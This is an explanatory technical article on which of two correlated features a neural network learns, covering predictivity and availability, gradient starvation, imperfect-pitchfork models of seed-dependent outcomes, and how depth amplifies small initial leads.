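# When a predictive advantage outweighs initialization noise in deciding which feature a network adopts

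## What does it mean for one feature to win, and what does the random seed change?

In machine learning, a feature is a property of an input that a neural network can use to predict the right answer, such as the colour of an object in a photograph or the language of a text. Training data often contain two features that each predict the answer, and a network may learn to rely on only one of them. For some pairs of features, the network adopts the same one in every training run, while for others the outcome varies between runs that differ only in the random numbers the training program drew. Whether the same feature wins every time depends on how much better it predicts the answer than the other feature does, and on how much those random numbers can change the result.

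A network uses its weights to turn an input into an output. Weights are adjustable numbers, and a toy model has a few dozen of them while a large language model has many billions. When training starts from scratch, the weights are random. The training program runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times or more, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step. A weight whose slope is near zero hardly moves.

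### Spanish code and English prose

The 2026 post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a training set in which every text labelled X is a Spanish passage containing program code and every text labelled Y is English prose. A network can label all of them correctly by detecting either the language or the code, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show which it learned. The researchers therefore used conflict cases, which are inputs on which two features that agreed in training point to different answers. Here, those are Spanish prose and English code. When the researchers fine-tuned a small language model (that is, trained an already capable model further) on the two classes, it labelled the conflict cases by language. An AI system ran most of the experiments, and the author thinks it more likely than not that at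 least one of the post's conclusions is wrong, but would bet at about 80% that the overall story holds.

We can write the network's confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. For simplicity, we assume that language contributes an amount $u_L$ and code an amount $u_C$. On a training text both contributions favour the right label, so its log-odds are $u_L + u_C$. On a conflict case such as Spanish prose, the log-odds for X are $u_L - u_C$. The training loss depends only on the sum, so contributions of 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3 all give the same loss, even though they lead to different behaviour on conflict cases. Something other than the training data must therefore determine the split.

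The post scores each contest by averaging the log-odds in favour of language across the two kinds of conflict case, Spanish prose and English code. The average cancels any preference the network has for the letter X regardless of the text, because that preference raises the log-odds on Spanish prose and lowers them by the same amount on English code.

### Predictivity and availability

Language and code predict the label equally well in this example, yet language won. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, explains how this can happen by separating a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right answer on the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how well it predicts. To vary the two independently, the researchers generated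 each example from two hidden numbers, one per feature, whose signs matched the label with a chosen probability. They then embedded both numbers in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied one by a larger factor than the other. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two signals. There, enlarging one shape was enough to make its signal more available.

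A feature can also be more available for reasons other than amplification. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract from the input and a hard one that requires an exclusive-or, which a single linear layer cannot compute. The hard feature was right 90% of the time, but networks preferred the easy one even when it was right only 80% of the time. In separate experiments on images of coloured, textured shapes, they trained a simple linear decoder on the internal activity of untrained networks. Colour was the easiest property to recover, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly, trained networks favoured the one that had been easier to recover. A researcher can therefore estimate availability before training begins, at least for simple features like these.

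In the Spanish-code example, the two features have equal predictivity, so the whole difference must lie in availability. This seems plausible because nearly every word of a passage reveals its language, whereas under the post's definition a passage counts as code if it contains a single line of code. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) draws the same distinction for language models, using the terms informativeness and extractability, and proposes that a model strongly encodes a language's identity when both are high.

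A feature's predictivity and availability both affect the strength of its learning signal. Its advantage is the percentage by which that signal exceeds its rival's, so an advantage of 10% means a signal 1.1 times as large.

### Why correlated features compete

Two features that predict the same label draw on the same error. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$ on an example whose right label has log-odds $m$. Its slope with respect to $m$ has size

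$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. This factor multiplies the example's contribution to the gradient of every weight, whichever feature the weight happens to serve. At the start, with $m$ near 0, it is 0.5. Once language alone has brought $m$ to 5, it is about 0.0067, some 75 times smaller. Code predicts the labels as well as ever, but almost no error remains for it to reduce, and the weights that might have detected it nearly stop moving.

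Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their model, every example of a class contains one feature, only a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. They stop training when the network reaches a required confidence on the class, then measure its confidence on an input that has only the rarer feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, its confidence on that input is at most 72%. They also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs. A network trained on the altered photographs classified altered test photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, which is below chance.

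Their equations also cover a case they do not dwell on. When $\lambda = 1$, both features occur in every example and grow at the same rate, so they keep whatever gap the initial weights gave them. Starvation alone therefore only preserves an existing lead. That lead may come from a difference in frequency or availability or, when the features are closely matched, from favourable initial weights.

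The formal treatment came with Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*. They study very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the internal features barely change in training and the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. They record, for each training example, how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly, and flip the signs so that positive always means towards the correct label. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting table into perpendicular directions. Each direction is a feature in their sense, and its singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength. The network's response to the feature at the end of training is $z_j^*$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

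$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger leaves the trained network responding less to $j$. They prove that this happens for two features that overlap slightly in the examples they occur in, when the loss is cross-entropy and $i$ is the stronger of the pair.

The choice of loss matters to the proof. Under squared error, a linearised network learns along each perpendicular direction independently. Under cross-entropy, learning along one direction depends on the others, because the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ depends on the total confidence from all of them. Language and code compete under either loss, because they coincide perfectly in the training set and so share their remaining error.

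In a simple demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the boundary used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard regularisation methods did not make the network use the vertical coordinate.

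The theorem has several limits. Its features are directions in a table of slopes, and they need not correspond to "language" or "code". Hermann and colleagues object that strength mixes predictivity with availability. The theorem compares end points, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues never explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The theorem also leaves out one way the seed might matter, which is by giving a feature a lucky early lead. A linear model with weight decay, the penalty on large weights that the proof assumes, has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any start, so random weights can influence the result only by altering the strengths.

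Later work has dropped the linear approximation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network in which a simple linear shortcut competes with an exclusive-or rule that is always correct. The shortcut grows exponentially fast and then suppresses the rule. The trained network is right on almost every input where the two agree and wrong on almost every input where they conflict. The proof requires the share of conflicting training examples to shrink towards zero as the input dimension grows, so it covers only very strong correlations. Some other papers use the term "gradient starvation" more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to transformers, the architecture behind language models, by approximating the loss as a quadratic bowl whose steep directions correspond to syntax and whose shallow ones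 correspond to meaning. In such a bowl, progress along one axis does not change the slope along the others. The argument therefore shows that meaning is learned more slowly than syntax, but not that learning syntax slows the learning of meaning.

### What a seed fixes

Computers produce random numbers with a deterministic generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's set-up, the randomness comes only from each neuron's initial weights and the examples in each batch. Practical training may add other sources, such as random cropping of images. When developers fine-tune an existing language model, as in the Spanish-code example, every run usually begins from the same weights, so the seed affects training mainly by changing the order of the data.

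Tachet des Combes and colleagues use a single neuron to show how the starting point can decide the outcome. The neuron initially responds to an example from each of two classes, and what it learns depends on the sizes of those two responses and its outgoing weight. When all three start at 0.1, the neuron ends up responding only to the first class. When the responses start at 0.2 and 0.9 and the weight at 0.2, it ends up responding to the second class instead. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each result. This example involves competing classes rather than features, but the same geometry applies. The seed determines where the network starts relative to such a boundary, and a large predictive advantage moves the boundary so far that hardly any seed starts the network on the side where the less predictive feature wins.

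### The win-probability curve

When we train a network many times with the same data, architecture and training procedure, changing only the seed, the win probability of language is the share of seeds on which language ends up controlling behaviour on conflict cases. This probability, $P(a)$, depends on language's advantage $a$ over code. At a true tie, exchanging the two features would change nothing, so $P(0) = 1/2$. The probability climbs towards 1 as language's advantage grows and falls towards 0 as its disadvantage grows. The less the seed can shift the outcome, the more steeply $P(a)$ rises.

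The decisive advantage is the smallest advantage at which the win probability reaches a stated level. At a level of 95%,

$$a_{95} = \min\{a : P(a) \ge 0.95\}.$$

Below this level, the features are nearly tied, and different seeds can give different winners often enough to matter. Researchers can choose where to set the level. Someone who can train twenty networks and discard an occasional exception may accept 95%, while someone who will train a single expensive model might want a much higher level.

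Locating this point takes more runs than most studies perform. A feature with a win probability of only 80% will still win five runs out of five about a third of the time, and ten out of ten about one time in nine. Ruling out a win probability below 95% at the usual 5% significance level takes 59 wins in a row. Hermann and Lampinen ran five networks per condition in their easy-versus-hard experiment, and Hermann and colleagues averaged over ten. Five or ten runs can show which feature is more likely to win, but they are too few to estimate well how often it loses.

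Some runs have no winner because the network uses both features, as it did in the plane when no straight line could separate the classes. Pezeshki and colleagues produced another case with images of digits whose colour matched the label in most training examples and opposed it in the test. An ordinary network followed colour and scored 23.7% on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which leaves some error for the second feature to reduce, raised the score to 68.4%, though they tuned the penalty with access to the test data. The penalised network had still learned colour, and on blank coloured images it followed colour as closely as the ordinary network did. When a digit was also present, its shape usually outweighed the colour. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence of something similar under weaker correlations, with separate groups of neurons carrying the shortcut and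 the rule. Because a losing feature may remain perfectly readable inside the network, winning has to mean controlling the network's behaviour when the features conflict.

A network can also adopt neither feature. When two features were nearly tied in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, about 40% of seeds produced a model that gave the same label to nearly every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. If 40% of seeds produce such a model and the rest divide evenly, each feature's win probability at a tie is 30% instead of 50%. The simplest remedy is to calculate the win probability only over runs with a winner and report the other runs separately.

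## How large must the advantage be in the simplest model of two competing features?

Gradient starvation preserves a lead that one feature already has. For the seed to determine which feature wins, something must also enlarge the lead, so that a tiny difference in the initial weights becomes a large difference in behaviour. The simplest equation with this property has a single variable, and we can calculate the whole win-probability curve from it.

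The model's variable is the lead, $x$, which is feature A's contribution to the network's output minus feature B's. In the Spanish-code example, $x$ would be $u_L - u_C$. On a conflict case, the network follows A if $x$ is positive and B if $x$ is negative.

### The pitchfork equation

Suppose at first that neither feature has an advantage, and that the lead changes during training according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - x^3.$$

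The term $rx$ makes the lead change in proportion to its size. When $r = 1$, a lead of 0.01 grows to about 0.027 after one unit of time and 0.074 after two. When $r$ is negative, the lead shrinks. The term $-x^3$ always pushes the lead toward zero. It is negligible at first, since the cube of 0.01 is one millionth, but it cancels the growth once $x$ reaches $\sqrt{r}$. It represents whatever limits the lead's growth, such as the two features using up the error they share.

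There is no $x^2$ term because the features are interchangeable. Swapping their names turns $x$ into $-x$, so it must also reverse the direction of change. Only odd powers of $x$ reverse sign when $x$ does. An $x^5$ term is allowed, but it is much smaller than the $x^3$ term when the lead is small.

If $r$ is below zero, every initial lead fades and the features end up contributing equally. If $r$ is above zero, $x = 0$ is still a resting point, but even the slightest lead grows, and training ends at $+\sqrt{r}$ (A wins) or $-\sqrt{r}$ (B wins). On a graph of the resting points against $r$, a single line splits into three at $r = 0$. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation because of its shape.

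In some models, $r$ is never positive. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, study a simple image generator that consists of one matrix of weights. Their data have a rotational symmetry that the random initial weights lack. With ample data, the asymmetry from the initial weights decays exponentially, as a lead does when $r$ is negative. With fewer samples than dimensions and no penalty on large weights, part of the asymmetry remains indefinitely, because the data do not affect some combinations of weights. For those combinations $r$ is zero, so training neither erases nor amplifies the asymmetry.

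### Adding an advantage

An advantage for A adds a constant push, $h$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h + rx - x^3.$$

This is the imperfect pitchfork. If B's signal raises its own contribution at speed $g$ and A's signal is larger by a fraction $a$, the push is $h = ag$. The thresholds below are therefore proportional to the percentage advantage, but converting them to percentages requires knowing $g$, which depends on the network and its training.

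The push breaks the pitchfork diagram into two curves. The upper curve is stable and rises smoothly from just above zero, when $r$ is negative, towards A's winning outcome as $r$ increases. The lower curve is shaped like a U lying on its side and exists only when $r$ is greater than $3(h/2)^{2/3}$. Its lower arm is the stable outcome in which B wins. Its upper arm is an unstable resting point that acts as a tipping point. Leads above it end with A winning, and leads below it end with B winning.

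### The structural threshold

If we hold $r$ fixed at a positive value and increase $h$, the tipping point and B's outcome move towards each other until they meet and vanish. To find where this happens, consider a negative lead. The terms $rx - x^3$ push it further towards B, and this push is strongest where the slope $r - 3x^2$ is zero, at $x = -\sqrt{r/3}$. Its size there is

$$h_{\text{structural}} = 2\left(\frac{r}{3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

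When $h$ is above this threshold, the lead cannot stay negative, so A wins from every starting point. For $r = 1$, the threshold is about 0.385.

Just above the threshold, the lead still changes slowly near the value where it would have settled in B's favor below the threshold. With $r = 1$ and $h = 0.395$, moving past this value takes about 24 units of time, whereas a small lead multiplies by 2.7 in one unit. A training run that stops too early could end there with B still dominant.

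### The statistical threshold

Below the structural threshold, the winner depends on which side of the tipping point the run begins. Near $x = 0$ the cubic term is negligible, so the tipping point lies close to $x = -h/r$. If the starting lead is $x_0$, the equation without its cubic term has the solution

$$x(t) = -\frac{h}{r} + \left(x_0 + \frac{h}{r}\right)e^{rt}.$$

A wins if the bracket is positive. Suppose that across seeds $x_0$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For small $h$, the win probability of A is then

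$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{rs}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If $r = 1$, $s = 0.05$ and $h = 0.1$, B wins only if the starting lead falls below $-0.1$, which is two standard deviations below the mean, so A wins on about 97.7% of seeds. To win with 95% probability, A needs $h = 1.645\,rs$, or about 0.082, which is roughly a fifth of the structural threshold. The tipping points used for the following table include the cubic term, which improves A's chances very slightly.

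| Advantage $h$ | Tipping point | Share of seeds on which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.05 | −0.050 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | −0.101 | 1 in 46 |
| 0.2 | −0.209 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.3 | −0.339 | fewer than 1 in 100 billion |
| 0.4 | none | none |

At $h = 0.2$, the outcome in which B wins is still stable. A network that started with a lead of $-0.5$ would move further towards B and stay there. But random initialization almost never produces such a start, so the seed no longer matters in practice, and a researcher who trained a thousand networks would probably see A win every time.

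The difference between the thresholds matters when training starts from a network that already prefers B. Reversing that preference requires an advantage above the structural threshold, which in this example is nearly five times the advantage that wins 95% of runs from random weights. A milder initial preference for B also lowers the win probability, which becomes $\Phi((m + h/r)/s)$ if the starting leads have mean $m$. With $m = -0.2$ and the other numbers as before, an advantage of 0.1 wins 2.3% of runs instead of 97.7%.

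Faster growth also gives the random seed more influence over which feature the network adopts. The formula divides $h$ by $r$ because a large $r$ amplifies the initial lead before the constant push $h$ has time to accumulate.

The statistical threshold is reached before the structural one only if the random starts are small compared with the final lead. When $s$ exceeds about $0.35\sqrt{r}$, the win probability is still below 95% as $h$ reaches the structural threshold. With $r = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, for instance, the win probability rises to 88% and then jumps to 100% when B's outcome disappears.

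### How a tiny bias chose the winner in other systems

Chemists and physicists studied the same problem decades earlier. Many molecules come in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. In 1953 F. C. Frank proposed a reaction scheme that could produce such an imbalance. Each form speeds up its own production, and the two forms remove each other in pairs. Kondepudi and Prigogine (2015) show in *Dissipative Structures*, a chapter of their thermodynamics textbook, that in a version of this scheme the balanced state becomes unstable once the raw materials are concentrated enough, and one form then takes over.

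The weak nuclear force could make the production rates of the two mirror-image forms differ by about one part in $10^{17}$. Kondepudi and Nelson (1985), in *Weak neutral currents and the origin of biomolecular chirality*, calculated that a bias this small could determine which form becomes dominant over about 15,000 years. Kondepudi, in *Selection of Molecular Chirality by Extremely Weak Chiral Interactions*, puts the probability that the favoured form becomes dominant at about 98%.

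The calculation uses the imperfect pitchfork with two changes. The growth rate $r$ rises slowly through zero, at a constant speed $c$, as the raw materials accumulate, and random fluctuations disturb the lead throughout. In the notation used here, with fluctuations of strength $\varepsilon$, Kondepudi and Prigogine's formula for the probability that the favoured branch wins is

$$P = \Phi(N), \qquad N = h\sqrt{\frac{2}{\varepsilon}}\left(\frac{\pi}{c}\right)^{1/4}.$$

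While $r$ is well below zero, any lead soon decays. Once $r$ is well above zero, the existing lead grows too fast for new disturbances to matter. The outcome is decided between these two stages, in a window whose length is proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$. The bias always pushes the same way, so its effect grows in proportion to the length of the window, while the effect of the fluctuations grows only as the square root of that length because they partly cancel. A slower sweep therefore increases the bias's effect relative to that of the fluctuations, but $N$ doubles only when the sweep is sixteen times slower.

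This remains speculative as an account of life's origin. Kondepudi and Prigogine point out that no experiment shows how self-amplifying reactions with the required properties could have arisen before life. The selection formula has better support. In *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986) built an electronic circuit that obeys a biased pitchfork equation and swept its control parameter at a constant rate while adding noise. Moss, Kondepudi and McClintock (1985) used the same kind of sweep in *Branch selectivity at the bifurcation of a bistable system with external noise* and found good agreement between the measured branch selection and the theory. The theory assumes that the noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise, but this seems to matter little. In *Branch selection in the presence of coloured noise*, Kondepudi,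 Moss and McClintock (1986) used noise that stayed correlated over time, and the correlation time barely affected which branch the system took.

Roques-Carmes, Salamin and colleagues (2023) measured the win-probability curve in detail in *Biasing the quantum vacuum to control macroscopic probability distributions*. They used an optical parametric oscillator, a laser-like device whose light settles into one of two opposite phases. Without a bias, quantum fluctuations choose each phase half the time. They injected an extremely weak pulse that favoured one phase and counted the outcomes over 20,000 trials at each setting. The probability followed the same normal curve, and the predicted position of the curve matched the data without any fitted parameters. By their formula, the favoured phase wins 97.7% of the time when the bias is half a photon per pulse. In their simulations, the final pulse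 contained ten billion photons.

The other phase remained available throughout, because such a weak bias leaves the two outcomes almost equally stable. The bias shifts the lead toward one phase while the light is still very faint. Roques-Carmes and colleagues found that this early stage essentially determines the final probabilities, and that no simulated run switched phase after the two groups had separated.

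Hochberg, Buhse and colleagues (2023), in *Chiral selectivity vs. noise in spontaneous mirror symmetry breaking*, expect a chemical bias to select the outcome deterministically once it is at least as large as the noise in the reaction rates. In Kondepudi's formula, a ratio of $N = 1$ gives the favoured form only an 84% chance of winning. However, Hochberg and colleagues compare the bias with the noise in a single reaction rate, whereas $N$ compares their accumulated effects over the whole window. A bias that only equals the noise in the rates can therefore produce a large $N$ if the window is long. Similarly, in a neural network, comparing a feature's advantage with the size of the initial weights means little until we know how much each contributes to the lead when the decision is made.

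### Does the equation describe a neural network?

A network has many variables, but the general theory of bifurcations gives part of the reason to think that a single lead can describe it. Kondepudi and Prigogine explain that when a balanced state loses stability, the new states that appear nearby often consist of the old state plus a fixed pattern multiplied by an amplitude. The amplitude has its own equation, however complicated the full system is. If there is one such pattern and swapping the two features leaves the problem unchanged, the amplitude is the lead and its equation is the pitchfork, provided the cubic term limits growth.

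*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of instability in a real but very small network. A "student" with two neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with two neurons. Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The teacher's weight vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. The analysis assumes unlimited data and infinitely small training steps, so the only randomness comes from the student's initial weights.

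When those weights are small, both student neurons first turn towards the direction midway between $v_1$ and $v_2$. They grow along it until they are nearly identical and the network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The neurons then separate, one moving to $v_1$ and the other to $v_2$.

The lead in this example is the difference between the two student neurons along the direction $v_1 - v_2$. Near the saddle it grows exponentially at a rate of

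$$\frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi r_s},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the teacher's vectors and $r_s$ is the length of each student vector at the saddle. This rate plays the part of $r$. For perpendicular teacher vectors it is about 0.60.

Two other results fit the pitchfork. Li and colleagues prove that almost every starting point leads to one of two end states, $(v_1, v_2)$ or $(v_2, v_1)$. They also show that, for suitable starting weights, the time to leave the saddle grows logarithmically as the initial difference shrinks. In the pitchfork, a lead of $x_0$ also takes about $\frac{1}{r}\ln(\delta/x_0)$ to grow to $\delta$. In simulations with random starts, the escape time increased with the logarithm of the input dimension, with a slope close to the predicted one half.

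Their network also has a counterpart to the slow sweep. The angle between the student's two neurons shrinks while the student's weights are small, and begins to grow only after the neurons' outputs are large enough to interfere with each other. This is much as if $r$ had risen through zero during training.

The analysis supports the term $rx$ but provides no evidence about $h$. The two end states compute the same function with the neurons' roles exchanged, so they are perfectly tied. The seed determines which neuron does which job but doesn't affect the network's final behaviour. The student also learns both of the teacher's directions, whereas the contest between language and code ended with one feature in control. To apply the imperfect pitchfork to features, we have to assume that a similar instability acts on their contributions and that an advantage adds a constant push. If an advantage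 instead multiplies a feature's rate of growth, as it can in layered networks, it adds hardly any push while the weights are tiny, and the size of advantage needed to decide the outcome will be different.

### Where the single lead breaks down

In the two-neuron network, several differences between the student neurons can also grow at once. The neurons can separate in directions perpendicular to both $v_1$ and $v_2$, which doesn't help them match the teacher. Near the saddle, these differences grow at half the rate of the useful difference, the one that does help. With 10,000 input dimensions, there are 9,998 perpendicular directions, and at a random start the differences along them have a combined size about 100 times that of the useful difference. If those proportions still held when the neurons reached the saddle, the useful difference would have to grow 10,000-fold to catch up, while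 the others grew 100-fold. Depending on how small the differences were at the start, the neurons might separate in a useless direction first and approach a different saddle.

Li and colleagues prove that training stays away from those other saddles if the neurons start on opposite sides along $v_1 - v_2$ and their perpendicular components are not too large in comparison. A random start puts the neurons on opposite sides only half the time. Training still reaches the teacher eventually from almost every start, so in a perfect tie a detour only slows training. If the two outcomes behaved differently, a detour could also change the winner, and a formula based only on the initial lead would not account for this.

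The same advantage wins less often against more rivals. Suppose A faces nine equally strong rivals instead of one, all ten features start with independent random strengths, and the feature that is ahead after adding A's advantage wins. An advantage that beats a single rival on 97.7% of seeds then beats all nine on only about 88%, because A has to overcome whichever rival starts strongest. The equations can also change, because three equal features can exchange places in more than one way and their symmetry doesn't rule out squared terms. A winning outcome can then appear abruptly while the balanced state is still stable, which can't happen in the pitchfork.

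Most pairs of real features are not interchangeable. Language and code, for example, differ in availability, so a squared term can appear even with only two features. Measuring the lead from $q/3$ instead of from zero removes a small squared term $qx^2$ and restores the imperfect pitchfork with new values of $h$ and $r$. But the average starting lead is then no longer zero, so equal predictivity may not give each feature half of the seeds. When the features differ greatly, higher powers of $x$ also matter, and the two contributions may grow at such different speeds that an equation for their difference alone no longer works.

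## How does depth turn a small initial lead into a winner?

In a network with several layers, a feature's influence on the output depends on the product of a chain of weights, one in each layer. A stronger signal therefore multiplies the speed at which the weights grow, whereas an advantage in the pitchfork equation adds a constant term. When two features are equally strong, training a two-layer network roughly preserves a small initial lead, but with three or more layers, training can enlarge that lead until one feature accounts for almost all of the prediction.

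### A race between two chains of weights

A linear network, which has no activation functions, is enough to show the effect. Suppose that two features agree on every training example, both equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Each feature has its own chain of $L$ weights, and all the weights in feature $i$'s chain have the same positive value $w_i$. The feature's signal has strength $c_i$, which works like the factor by which Hermann and colleagues amplified one of their two hidden numbers. The feature contributes $c_i w_i^L$ to the output, and training tries to bring the two contributions to a total of 1. The residual $r$ is the part still missing:

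$$r = 1 - c_1 w_1^L - c_2 w_2^L.$$

This is a worked model, simple enough to solve by hand, and not a published result. Under squared error, the slope for any one weight is the residual multiplied by the signal and by the other $L-1$ weights in the chain, so

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = c_i\, r\, w_i^{L-1}.$$

Dividing the growth rate of $w_i$ by $w_i$ gives its percentage growth rate, $c_i r w_i^{L-2}$. When $L = 2$, the last factor is 1, so the weights of equally strong features grow by the same percentage whatever their sizes, and a 10% lead stays at 10%. When $L = 3$, a weight that is 10% larger has a percentage growth rate 1.1 times as high, so its lead widens.

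For example, suppose a network has three layers and two features with equal signals of strength 1 and starting weights of 0.011 and 0.010. After 50 units of time, the weights are about 0.024 and 0.020. After 85 units, they are about 0.17 and 0.067, a ratio of about two and a half. Within a few more units, the feature with the larger weight fits nearly all of the residual, while the other weight has reached only about 0.1.

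We can calculate the final split without following the weights through time. Both features share the same residual, so dividing each equation by $c_i w_i^{L-1}$ leaves the same quantity, $r$, on the right. Integrating and subtracting gives a combination of the two weights that never changes during training. With two layers it is

$$\frac{\ln w_1}{c_1} - \frac{\ln w_2}{c_2},$$

and with three or more it is

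$$\frac{w_1^{2-L}}{c_1} - \frac{w_2^{2-L}}{c_2}.$$

For equal signals, the first expression keeps the ratio $w_1/w_2$ constant, and the second keeps the difference between $1/w_1^{L-2}$ and $1/w_2^{L-2}$ constant. With three layers and the same starting weights, that difference is $90.9 - 100 = -9.1$. When $w_1$ reaches about 1, $w_2$ must therefore be about $1/10.1$, whose cube is about 0.001. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

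| Layers of weights | Final share of the feature that started at 0.011 | Final share of the feature that started at 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05% | 49.95% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |

Three layers produce a winner-take-all outcome only when the weights start small. If they start at 0.11 and 0.10, the split is about 87 to 13, because the residual shrinks to zero before the lead has time to widen. With still larger starting weights, the lead changes even less and the network is closer to lazy training. The calculation also assumes very small training steps, and large steps can break the conservation laws.

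### How much advantage cancels a head start

If the second feature starts 10% ahead, at 0.011 against 0.010, then with two layers the first feature's signal must be about 2% stronger for their final contributions to be equal. The head start is a single factor of 1.1, whereas a stronger signal speeds up growth throughout a long exponential period, in which each weight becomes roughly 65 times larger. If both weights start a hundred times smaller, this period lasts about twice as long and a signal about 1% stronger is enough. A smaller initialization in a two-layer network therefore favours the feature with the stronger signal over the one with the larger initial weight.

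With three or more layers, this benefit disappears. If the residual stayed at 1, a chain that started at $w_i$ would grow without limit as time approached

$$\frac{1}{(L-2)\,c_i\,w_i^{L-2}}.$$

In practice the residual runs out shortly before the earlier deadline, so the chain with that deadline wins. Feature 1 wins if $c_1 w_1^{L-2}$ is larger than $c_2 w_2^{L-2}$. If one feature's starting weight is 10% larger, the other feature's signal must be $1.1^{L-2}$ times as strong to cancel that lead. Shrinking both starting weights by the same factor postpones both deadlines proportionally, which makes the win more complete without changing which feature wins.

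| Layers of weights | Advantage needed, weights near 0.01 | Advantage needed, weights near 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 21% | 21% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |

The winner also changes much more abruptly in the deeper network. With three layers and weights near 0.01, an advantage of 9% leaves the first feature with 13% of the prediction, and an advantage of 11% gives it 83%. With two layers, even an advantage of 10% gives it only about two thirds.

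These results fit the imperfect pitchfork once we measure the lead on a logarithmic scale. Let $y = \ln(w_1/w_2)$, let $a$ be feature 1's advantage, and let $c$ and $w$ be the typical signal and weight. When $y$ and $a$ are small,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} \approx c\,r\,w^{L-2}\,\bigl[a + (L-2)\,y\bigr].$$

Inside the bracket, the predictive advantage contributes $a$, and the lead $y$ amplifies itself at a rate of $L-2$. The factor outside the bracket scales both effects equally, so it cannot change which feature wins. With two layers, the amplification vanishes and only the advantage remains. With three or more, the tipping point lies near $y = -a/(L-2)$.

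If the starting value of $y$ varies across seeds with a normal distribution of mean zero and standard deviation $s$, feature 1's win probability in a deep race from small weights is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/c_2)}{(L-2)\,s}\right).$$

Suppose each starting weight varies independently by about 10% from seed to seed, so that $s$ is about 0.14. The decisive advantage at the 95% level is then about 26% with three layers and 59% with four. With two layers and weights near 0.01, it is about 5% if winning means making the larger contribution.

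Random initialization usually produces much more variation than this. If each chain's common starting weight is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, a feature in the three-layer race needs a signal almost 13 times as strong as its rival's to win 95% of the time. This figure does not carry over directly to wide networks, because a real network has many chains through which it could learn each feature, and the best-placed chains for two features may have much closer starting weights.

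### A better predictor can recover

In the worked model, both features are equally predictive, but one has a stronger signal. If one feature is instead right more often, the features compete in much the same way early in training, with $c_i$ equal to each feature's correlation with the label. For two equally common classes, that correlation is twice the feature's accuracy minus one. A feature that is always right has a correlation of 1, and one that is right 95% of the time has a correlation of 0.9, so the first has an advantage of about 11%.

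The later stage differs because the two features no longer share exactly the same residual. Suppose the perfect predictor starts at 0.010 and the imperfect one at 0.012 in a three-layer race. The imperfect feature has a 20% head start, which outweighs the perfect predictor's 11% advantage, and takes over after about 92 units of time. But it still gives the wrong answer on 5% of the training examples, and these errors keep the perfect predictor's weights growing at 19% of their original speed. After roughly 40 more units, the perfect predictor takes over.

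If the features never disagree in training, nothing drives such a recovery. The recovery can also fail if the network removes its last errors another way, such as by memorizing the examples it still gets wrong. An experiment that stops early may count the imperfect feature as the winner, while a longer run with the same seed may give the opposite result.

### Exact solutions for real layers

The growth law for a single chain comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied deep linear networks and separated the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. If $s$ is a mode's strength in the data and $u$ is how much of it the network has learned, their equation in the present notation is

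$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u),$$

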